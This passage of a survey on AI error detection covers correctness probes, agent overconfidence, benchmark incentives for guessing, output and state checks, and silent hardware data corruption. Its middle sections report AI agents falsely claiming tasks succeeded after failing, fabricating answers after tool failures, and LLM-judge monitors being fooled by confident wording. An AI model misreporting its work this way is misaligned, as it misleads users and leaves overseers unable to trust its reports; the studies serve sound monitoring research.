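A probe can estimate from the model's activations whether an answer is right, much as the robot probe in the previous section estimated progress. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical way to build one. The researchers pair a correct answer with an incorrect one for each question, run the model on both, and record every layer's activations at the last token. They then fit a logistic regression for each layer and keep the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate set of questions. A finished probe takes almost no computing time to run, but building one requires answers already marked right or wrong and access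 to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models lack.

A probe may detect something that is only correlated with correctness. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used activations from 444 programming tasks, recorded before the model had written any code, to predict whether the first attempt would pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted this better than chance, so the researchers also trained a probe on activations after subtracting the part that could be linearly predicted from prompt length.

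The evidence on transfer to new tasks is mixed. Farquhar and colleagues found that their activation classifier performed worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using activations recorded before the answer began. On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. These findings are compatible because a probe can lose accuracy on new questions and still beat stated confidence, which is often a weak predictor.

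### Errors that repeat every time

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten sampled answers are identical, whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address errors a model makes consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested several detectors on both self-consistent and inconsistent errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer, and inconsistent otherwise. The tests used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, on science and trivia. The table gives the range of AUROC across models and question sets.

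| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked about its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

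Semantic entropy often scored below chance at detecting self-consistent errors because Tan and colleagues selected wrong answers that hardly vary. Some of the right answers do vary, so they can look more uncertain than the wrong ones.

The problem may grow as models improve. On the science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models of the Qwen and Llama families, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly, so a larger share of the remaining errors were ones that resampling cannot catch. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply a concept the same way across related medical prompts. More consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' benchmark scores.

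The last row of the table shows one way to avoid this problem. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's activations. This helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time to some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B repeated that answer on only 9.6% of them.

### Agents' confidence in their own success

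With an agent, the model has to predict whether a whole task will succeed after many steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent must change several files of a real program. One copy of a model did the task, and another estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, or after reading the finished code. In a fourth condition, the prompt told the second copy to look for bugs in the finished code before giving its estimate.

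| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were heavily overconfident, and seeing the finished code did not improve their ranking of the tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code anchors the estimate. The differences are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks. Claude's score of 0.64 before the work, for example, has a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.78.

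Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly further on runs that went on to succeed. Asking the models to look for bugs improved calibration but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, looking for bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad code by almost the same amount, so simple recalibration would have worked as well.

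*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence was too high under all three methods it tried, but judged the scores useful for ranking. On Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, even the ranking was close to chance, so an operator would need to check the ranking on their own tasks.

Activations appear to predict an agent's success better than token probabilities do, at least in small models. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained a probe to predict success from the activations at the end of each action, averaged over the run. They tested three open coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks of up to 10 turns. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, against 0.45 to 0.70 for recalibrated token probabilities. On one model's Python tasks, these probabilities had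 a calibration error of only 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, because they stayed close to the average success rate whether or not the run had succeeded. They trained and tested the probe on the same kinds of task, and it averages over a complete run, so the results don't show that it would work on new tasks or detect a failing run early enough to stop it.

Developers can also train a model's confidence directly, for example by rewarding the model for a low Brier score. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier work of this kind trained confidence only in single answers, not in whether an agent would eventually succeed at a long task.

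### Why models give confident wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues trace confident mistakes to two causes, one in pretraining and one in how developers grade models. Their argument about pretraining compares producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a mixture that is half valid statements and half random false ones, and use the model as a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

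error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a simple kind of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, rescaling the probabilities would fit the training text better. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. If someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't tell the correct date from the 364 others, so misclassification is high and so is the error rate. In a simplified setting, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an approximate minimum for the error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

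Xu and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2024, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises as a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid it by saying "I don't know" to everything else. Much of the disagreement is over whether "I don't know" counts as an error.

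The second cause is that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

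Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5 mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

In a test of a simple remedy, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score at every penalty. With no penalty, the remedy was instead to choose the better of the two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero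 without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

This experiment shows that the scoring rule affects which method looks best, but it doesn't test whether training under a new rule produces more reliable models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that it can. Giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

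*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that the reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. Changing how benchmarks score "I don't know" would not remove this pressure toward confident answers.

Another limitation is that a model may give a false answer either because it cannot retrieve the fact or because training rewarded it for not declining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. To complement their work, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs, so a difference in its behaviour would point to the incentive.

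## Checking outputs against rules, tests and the state of the world

Catching a mistake that a model repeats every time requires evidence from outside the model. A program can compare the output with a rule, run it against a test, or check whether the action it describes took place. Most of these checks use few resources and give the same result each time they run on the same output, but someone has to know in advance what a correct output looks like.

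### Rules and consistency checks

The simplest rules cover format and range. A booking system can reject 31 February as a date, and a payment system can reject a refund larger than the original payment. Other rules compare an output with earlier ones. If a car's software places a cyclist 20 metres ahead and then 35 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, at least one position is wrong, because the gap would have to be growing at 150 metres a second. The rule can't identify which position is wrong. These rules all miss plausible mistakes, such as a refund of $68 when the customer is owed $86.

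Rules can check an agent's final answer against the record of its run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested one rule that recomputes any total in the answer from the tool results, and another that confirms the agent made every call the task required. Recomputing totals caught 60% of failed runs. The two rules together caught 96% and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while a statistical monitor trained on healthy runs caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63. Dubey wrote the rules after looking at failures in those same runs, but on 120 later runs they still caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy ones. The runs mostly used small models on tasks with an exact total and a known list of required calls, so the rules had more to check than they would in many real tasks.

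In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools that four agents were using. Their monitor looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and recomputes sums, averages and counts, while a language model supervises the steps. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once. The monitor cut made-up answers from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was made up. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

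The monitor helped much less when a tool returned only part of the data with no error message, reducing made-up answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one such run, the agent received only half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Recomputing the total from those rows would not catch the error, because it gives $32,000 again.

A rule can also be too strict. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a refund desk with a written procedure. A script followed the procedure perfectly, except for faults inserted into some runs. A rule requiring the tools in a fixed order caught all 50 runs with a wrong tool and raised no false alarms on correct scripted runs. But on runs by an actual agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that had passed every other rule, so an operator would have to review more than half of them.

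### Executable tests

If the output is a program, a monitor can run it. A test of a sorting program might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3 in return. The tester doesn't always need to know the right answer, because it can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Checking only the order isn't enough, since a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

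Similarly, anyone can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, even if the solution was hard to find. Program tests are usually weaker because they cover only some inputs and can contain mistakes. If the model that wrote the program also writes its tests, one misreading of the task can affect both, and the incorrect program will pass.

### Reading back the state

When an agent is asked to book a flight or edit a file, a monitor can check whether it did. The monitor records the relevant state before the agent acts, reads it again afterwards, and compares the difference with the change the task called for. It should read the database or file directly, because a tool's reply may be wrong. Some databases take time to show a change, so the monitor may also need to wait and read again before raising an alarm.

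*OpenComputer* (2026) compared a coded check of this kind with a language-model judge on 120 computer tasks that agents had carried out. The coded check agreed with human reviewers on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed with them on 95. The judge worked from the record of actions and screenshots, which can look right when the underlying file is wrong.

The final state can be correct even if the agent broke the rules on the way. In *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer service in regulated industries, GPT-5.4 reached the right outcome by a faulty procedure in 43% of its runs, and GLM-5.1 did so in 56%. A language model helped judge the procedures, so these rates are approximate. A state check also can't show where an agent went wrong, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out.

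### Tasks with no independent criterion

All of these checks depend on an oracle, the software testing term for any means of deciding whether a result is correct. A benchmark has one because its designers wrote down the correct final state for each task. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, points out that a live service has no such answer key. Whether a particular customer should get a refund depends on the policy, the booking and what the customer has said, and the company gave the agent the job of working that out.

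The problem is worse for a summary, a legal argument or a research plan, where often the only reliable check is for an expert to redo much of the work. A program can check parts of the output, for instance that every figure in a summary appears in the source, but it can't easily detect whether the summary left out the most important point. Because they have nothing better, many companies have a second language model read the record of the run and judge whether the agent succeeded.

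### Agents that claim success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested how well such judges detect **false success**, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it has not. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) notes that most tool-use benchmarks, like the question-answering benchmarks in the previous section, give false success the same score as an honest failure.

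The main data came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A run passes only if the final state matches the answer key. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families and sorted the 1,730 failures by the agent's closing message.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
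| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs. False successes made up about 6% of all runs. Their share of failed runs ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to produce written reasoning for why the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

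In telecom, the simulated customer could also verify the state, and Advani suggests this may have reduced false claims. The study doesn't test this explanation. Telecom was the only domain with such a customer, it produced 15 false successes, and its tasks differed in other ways. A test would need to run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the state.

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on how a message is worded. Agents had recorded success in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. Advani excluded two agent designs that record success every time they finish. The models included GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, which are far behind current ones.

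### How the judges compared with a simple classifier

Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a sample of the tau2-bench runs under several prompts. Their best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, and giving the judge the benchmark's task specification did not improve it. A text classifier that weighs words and pairs of words reached 0.83 on tasks it had not trained on. On AppWorld, a classifier that used only the names of the agents' software calls reached 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54.

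The AppWorld test contained no successful runs and compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. A perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed the task, would answer no every time and score 0.5. The judges' low scores there are therefore weak evidence against them, and the classifier's 0.95 doesn't show that it can tell a false success from a real one.

Another of Advani's comparisons is unfair to the judges, because false successes were much more common in the best judge's test than in the classifier's. With 10% of runs flagged, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, so it caught false successes in 5% of its test runs. Those were 72% of the total, so about 7% of the runs were false successes. The same calculation for the judge, with 58% of its flags correct, gives about 45%.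 At that rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is the better comparison.

The classifier is useful mainly for choosing which runs a person should review. Half of its flags at that setting were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. A simpler version recovered to 0.79–0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain.

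### Why the judges failed

According to Advani, judges take confident language as evidence of success. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent used phrases such as "has been processed" than when it admitted failure. The classifier had learned from labelled examples, so it did not need to assume that a confident agent was right.

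This can't be the whole explanation, because hiding the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and hiding everything the agent wrote gave 0.61. With only the customer's requests and the tool record, the judge still had to work out which changes the task required and whether the agent had made them, and it did this poorly.

The labels have weaknesses too. Advani's program sorted the closing messages by matching phrases, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 91.5% of a sample of 200. But the program never checked whether the specific action reported in the message had happened, so if an agent issued a refund that the policy forbids and truthfully reported it, the run would count as a false success.

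The phrase matching may also have helped the classifier. A message containing "I cannot" could not count as a clear false success, but it could appear in a successful run, because refusing is sometimes correct. Removing the classifier's 30 most important words and phrases barely changed its score, which is some evidence against this, but that test allowed the same tasks to appear in both the training and test data. The study is a single-author workshop paper, and its finding about judges needs support from other work.

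### Later tests of judges and false claims

Im provides some of that support. In 2,160 new runs of the airline and retail tasks, a judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. In 11 runs, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had changed the database when the policy required it to refuse. The judge passed at least 10 of them, even with the policy in its prompt. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct runs.

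A check that uses no language model caught all 11. It tests only whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred. The benchmark's answer key specifies whether a change was called for, so a live service would need another way to decide when a change is allowed. The check would also pass a permitted refund of the wrong amount.

Mohammadi found a judge that performed much better. On the simulated refund desk, a 14-billion-parameter model told to check every step flagged all 200 runs with a fault that left the final reply unchanged, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check, and none of 100 correct runs. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

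This does not overturn Advani's result, because the faults were artificial and the judge had a complete procedure to compare them with. The judge that checked every step also caught only 18% of the false promises added to replies, which were the faults most like a false success. By contrast, the judge in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) could generally identify false claims from the tool calls, as when an agent wrote that it had attached an employee handbook to an email and the call contained no attachment.

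Agreement rates can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a coded rule on 1,917 runs, with each checking whether the tool results supported the answer. The two agreed 77.6% of the time, but the judge accepted only 6.4% of answers and the rule 20.9%. Two checkers accepting answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time.

How often models falsely claim success depends heavily on the situation. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a tool call that had visibly failed, and 22.8% of the replies claimed success. Among the first three models they tested, false claims were concentrated in tasks where the user demanded one of a few fixed answers or asked the model to hide the failure, and were close to zero when the request was neutral.

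When the prompt required separate entries for status, evidence, limitations and next action, the overall rate fell to 0.8%. Stating the evidence separately also gives a monitor something specific to look up. But every tool call in the test failed, so the results don't show whether the format makes models deny real successes.

### Tracing a claimed refund

In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund of $686, but the database has no record of it. A monitor could trace such a claim as follows, using a hypothetical tool log:

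1. It extracts the claim from the message, which is a refund of $686 on this customer's booking.
2. It searches the tool log for a call that issues refunds. The agent looked up the booking and calculated the amount, but never made the call.
3. It searches the payments database for refunds on that booking since the conversation began, and finds none.
4. It holds back the message and passes the case to a person, or tells the agent that no refund exists.

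The log and the database together can also narrow down the cause:

| Refund call in the log | Refund in the database | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The agent claimed something it never attempted |
| Returned an error | None | The agent ignored or misreported the error |
| Returned success | None | The refund software hid a failure, or the database has not updated yet |
| Returned success | $868 | The agent requested the wrong amount, or the software changed it; the log shows which |
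| Returned success | $686 | The claim is true, but the refund may still break the airline's policy |

A judge that reads the log carefully could catch the first two problems. But if the refund software reports success after a failure, the log is wrong, and only checking the database can reveal the error.

### Software that hides failed operations

A few lines of ordinary code are enough to produce a false log:

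```
def refund(booking, amount):
    try:
        save_refund(booking, amount)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("refund not saved")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

If the database is unavailable, `save_refund` raises an exception to signal that the save failed. The `except` block catches it and writes a warning to a log that the agent never reads. The function then returns "ok", so the agent tells the customer that the refund has gone through. To fix this, the function should return "ok" only after a successful save and otherwise pass the error on.

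This function lacks what *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) calls "failure truthfulness", which means that a system's outputs accurately represent whether it succeeded. AIRA is a set of 15 checks for finding code without this property. A scanner automates 13 of them, including checks for success reported after a failure, exceptions that code catches and ignores, and tests that cover successful operations but not failed ones. The other two need a human reviewer.

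Parris proposes that AI coding tools are especially prone to this fault. Human raters and simple tests penalise a program that crashes more than one that finishes with a wrong result, so training may teach models to hide errors. Parris scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.8.

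That ratio covers every kind of serious finding, not just false reports of success. The clearest difference was in exception handling, where the scanner counted 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. Human files had more problems with unsupervised background tasks. An earlier comparison of 600 files found a ratio of only 1.3 overall and almost no difference in Python. The files may also have differed in purpose, and none of these comparisons tests whether training is the cause. Parris suggests comparing models before and after training on human feedback.

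A flagged pattern isn't always a defect, since a fallback can be deliberate, like the one Cloudflare chose for its proxy. But a fallback is safe to rely on only if the system reports that it is using one.

Parris also had a language model apply the same checks to three files. The scanner had reported seven failures in one file and eight in another, and the model marked all 15 as passes. In the third file, the scanner had reported seven failures, and the model marked two of them as passes. Three files are a small sample and the scanner can be wrong, but the result is a reason not to rely on a language model alone to find code that hides its errors.

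## Detecting errors in the hardware and software that run the model

A sound model can still give a wrong answer if the hardware or software running it introduces arithmetic errors. A large language model needs billions of multiplications for each token, and a faulty chip, compiler or server can corrupt some of them without crashing or reporting an error. Engineers call this **silent data corruption** when the hardware is at fault. The user sees only a strange or slightly worse answer and will probably blame the model.

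### Processors that miscalculate

Some processors keep running but sometimes give wrong results, although most software is written as if a processor either works or stops. Google and Meta, which both run very large fleets of computers, reported such processors in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes "mercurial" cores at Google, processing units that sometimes miscalculated even though they had passed the manufacturer's tests. Google found a few per several thousand machines, and some cores began to miscalculate only long after installation. Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors. One calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, and rows went missing from a database as a result. Error-correcting memory, which can repair a flipped bit, is little help because the number is already wrong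 when it reaches memory.

Radiation can also corrupt data in a healthy chip. On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt flight-control data on its A320 family. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that the fleet numbered about 6,000 jets and that the warning followed an incident on a JetBlue flight. According to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), the aircraft lost altitude with its autopilot still engaged, and 15 people reported injuries. In the worst case, the fault could have moved the elevators, which control the aircraft's pitch, far enough to overstress the structure. The European regulator ordered airlines to replace one version of the flight computer before the next flight. The protection has to work in flight because a flipped bit leaves no damage, so a later test on the ground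 could find nothing wrong with the computer.

A defective chip, by contrast, keeps making errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) added checks to thousands of training jobs on machine-learning chips already known to be defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days of checking. This is much higher than the rate from radiation, but if the errors came at random, eight hours of checking would have less than a 1% chance of catching one.

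### Corruption during training

Training a large model combines results from thousands of chips at every step, so one wrong number can spread to the whole model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites two early industry reports of silent corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

More recent figures are similar. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. That is about one incident every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributed 37 interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 5.5% of the total, to numerical problems or silent corruption. All these figures leave out corruption that nobody noticed.

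Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured how silent corruption affects a model, using 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for it. They paired each with a healthy server and ran identical training on both. The compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy servers gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

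In one experiment, researchers compared each faulty server with a healthy one after each part of the model and overwrote the faulty server's results with the healthy server's, so errors could not build up. Three faulty servers made no errors under these conditions. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values from the forward computation of attention were wrong, while on ten others fewer than 1 in 60,000 were. In a second experiment, the researchers corrected the model only at the end of each training step. The gradient, which determines how the step changes the model's weights, was never off by more than 5.1%.

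They then let the errors accumulate. The weights drifted away from those on the healthy servers, but the training loss, the usual measure of training progress, stayed almost identical, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the errors.

Different weights do not necessarily make a worse model. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on these servers, most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained on healthy hardware, and their answers differed from those of the healthy-hardware models no more than if the training data had come in another order. But on one server, the loss jumped near the end of training on a set of reading questions, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 91% on healthy hardware. The same server produced normal models on other tasks.

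These experiments ran each model entirely on one faulty server, which makes the effects easier to see than in a large cluster. But the frequent comparisons kept the chips less busy, and some chips then made fewer errors.

### Screening machines and repeating computations

An operator can screen an idle machine by running a job whose correct result is already known. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes one such test, in which a single server trains a model for a fixed number of steps, using the same data each time and fully repeatable operations. Every run should produce the same model, so a server that produces a different one may be faulty.

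Screening misses many faulty chips. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs at ByteDance. Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, say that offline diagnostic tools catch about 70%. The figures may differ because they cover different tests and GPUs.

Hardware errors are hard to detect partly because they are erratic. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. The errors also depended on the data, appearing only when the numbers being multiplied fell within certain ranges. Chips also deteriorate. Zheng and colleagues found only a quarter of their cases before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

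The alternative is to repeat the real work. A second run on the same chip will reveal an occasional error but not one that recurs every time, so it is safer to use different hardware. Zheng and colleagues built a system that does this across a cluster:

1. After something suspicious, such as a sudden jump in the loss, the system divides the cluster into two halves. Each half runs the same model on the same data, with random choices and the order of operations fixed.
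2. It computes a short fingerprint of the results at each boundary between stages of the model. A mismatch shows which stage has gone wrong.
3. It repeats the faulty step on the suspect group of GPUs and on a healthy group, and compares every intermediate result. The first difference leads to the defective GPU.

If two machines disagree, engineers know only that at least one is wrong, so the third step needs a group that they have reason to trust. The fingerprints add 3% to the running time. ByteDance has used the system to deal with 40 incidents.

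Engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before they diagnosed a hardware fault. Zheng and colleagues describe a case with ten training runs from the same saved model. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two. It jumped again in later runs, but at different steps. A software bug would normally recur at the same step, so this pattern suggested a hardware fault.

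Repeating every computation would double the computing needed for training. Ma and colleagues propose adding one spare copy of the model that repeats the work of a different copy at each step. With 100 copies, this adds about 1% more computing and checks each copy once every 100 steps. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, instead repeat the parts of attention where errors in the forward computation did lasting damage. Their full method, which includes two other safeguards, adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, repeat the latest training step only when the resulting change to the model looks harmful.

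Both of these lower-overhead methods worked in tests with artificial faults on models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters, but real faults may behave differently. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit errors, so a test that flips one bit at a time would be unrealistic.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

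Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and there is a way to check a product without repeating it. Huang and Abraham introduced the method in 1984. Take the product

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     AB = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |          | 43  50 |
```

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by the column of these totals gives 41 and 93, which must equal the row totals of AB. Similarly, the columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying the row of these totals by B gives 62 and 72, which must equal the column totals of AB.

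If a flipped bit turns the 50 into 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the second column to 80 instead of 72. The wrong number must be where that row and column cross, and it is 8 too large, so the program can correct it without multiplying the matrices again.

Errors that cancel out can defeat these checksums. Suppose the chip returns this instead:

```
C = | 20  21 |
    | 42  51 |
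```

All four entries are wrong, but every row and column still has the right total.

### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a check in the 1970s that uses random numbers to avoid this weakness. The program picks a column r whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. If C is the true product, the two are always equal. For the wrong C above, there are four possibilities:

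| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (20, 42) | Error found |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (21, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | Error missed |

One round therefore misses the error with probability 1/2. The last row is the same as the row-total checksum, which would miss this error no matter how many times the program repeated the check.

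A wrong product passes the check with probability at most 1/2. Suppose the entry of C in row i, column j is wrong, and fix every entry of r except the j-th. Changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between Cr and A(Br) in row i by the size of the error. That difference can't be zero both before and after, so the check misses the error for at most one of the two values. Each round with a fresh r at least halves the chance of a miss, which falls below one in a million after 20 rounds.

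The check also takes little computation. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. One round of the check takes at most about 50 million, because it only multiplies a matrix by a single column.

### The problem of rounding

These examples use whole numbers, which a computer can add exactly. Models use rounded numbers, often in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, this format can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives the same result. But if the program adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. The program adds up the same products in a different order when it computes A(Br) than when it computes Cr, so the two results can differ even on a chip that works correctly.

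The usual remedy is to raise an alarm only if the difference is larger than rounding could cause. Ma and colleagues used a standard limit, which is valid only if the number of terms in each sum times the rounding unit is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16. When they applied the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy servers.

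In 32-bit arithmetic, the check flagged frequent errors on only one of the 15 faulty servers. Ma and colleagues suggest three reasons: many errors may have been too small to exceed the limit, some may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications, and running the check may have made errors rarer by keeping the chips less busy.

Lei and colleagues had more success with AEGIS, a two-stage system. The matrix units in modern GPUs multiply low-precision numbers but add up the results at higher precision. AEGIS uses this higher precision for its checksums, which makes corruption easier to tell from rounding. It treats a mismatch as a possible error and saves the details. When the GPU is next idle, AEGIS repeats the computation and compares the two results bit by bit. It also compares results that training already computes twice to save memory.

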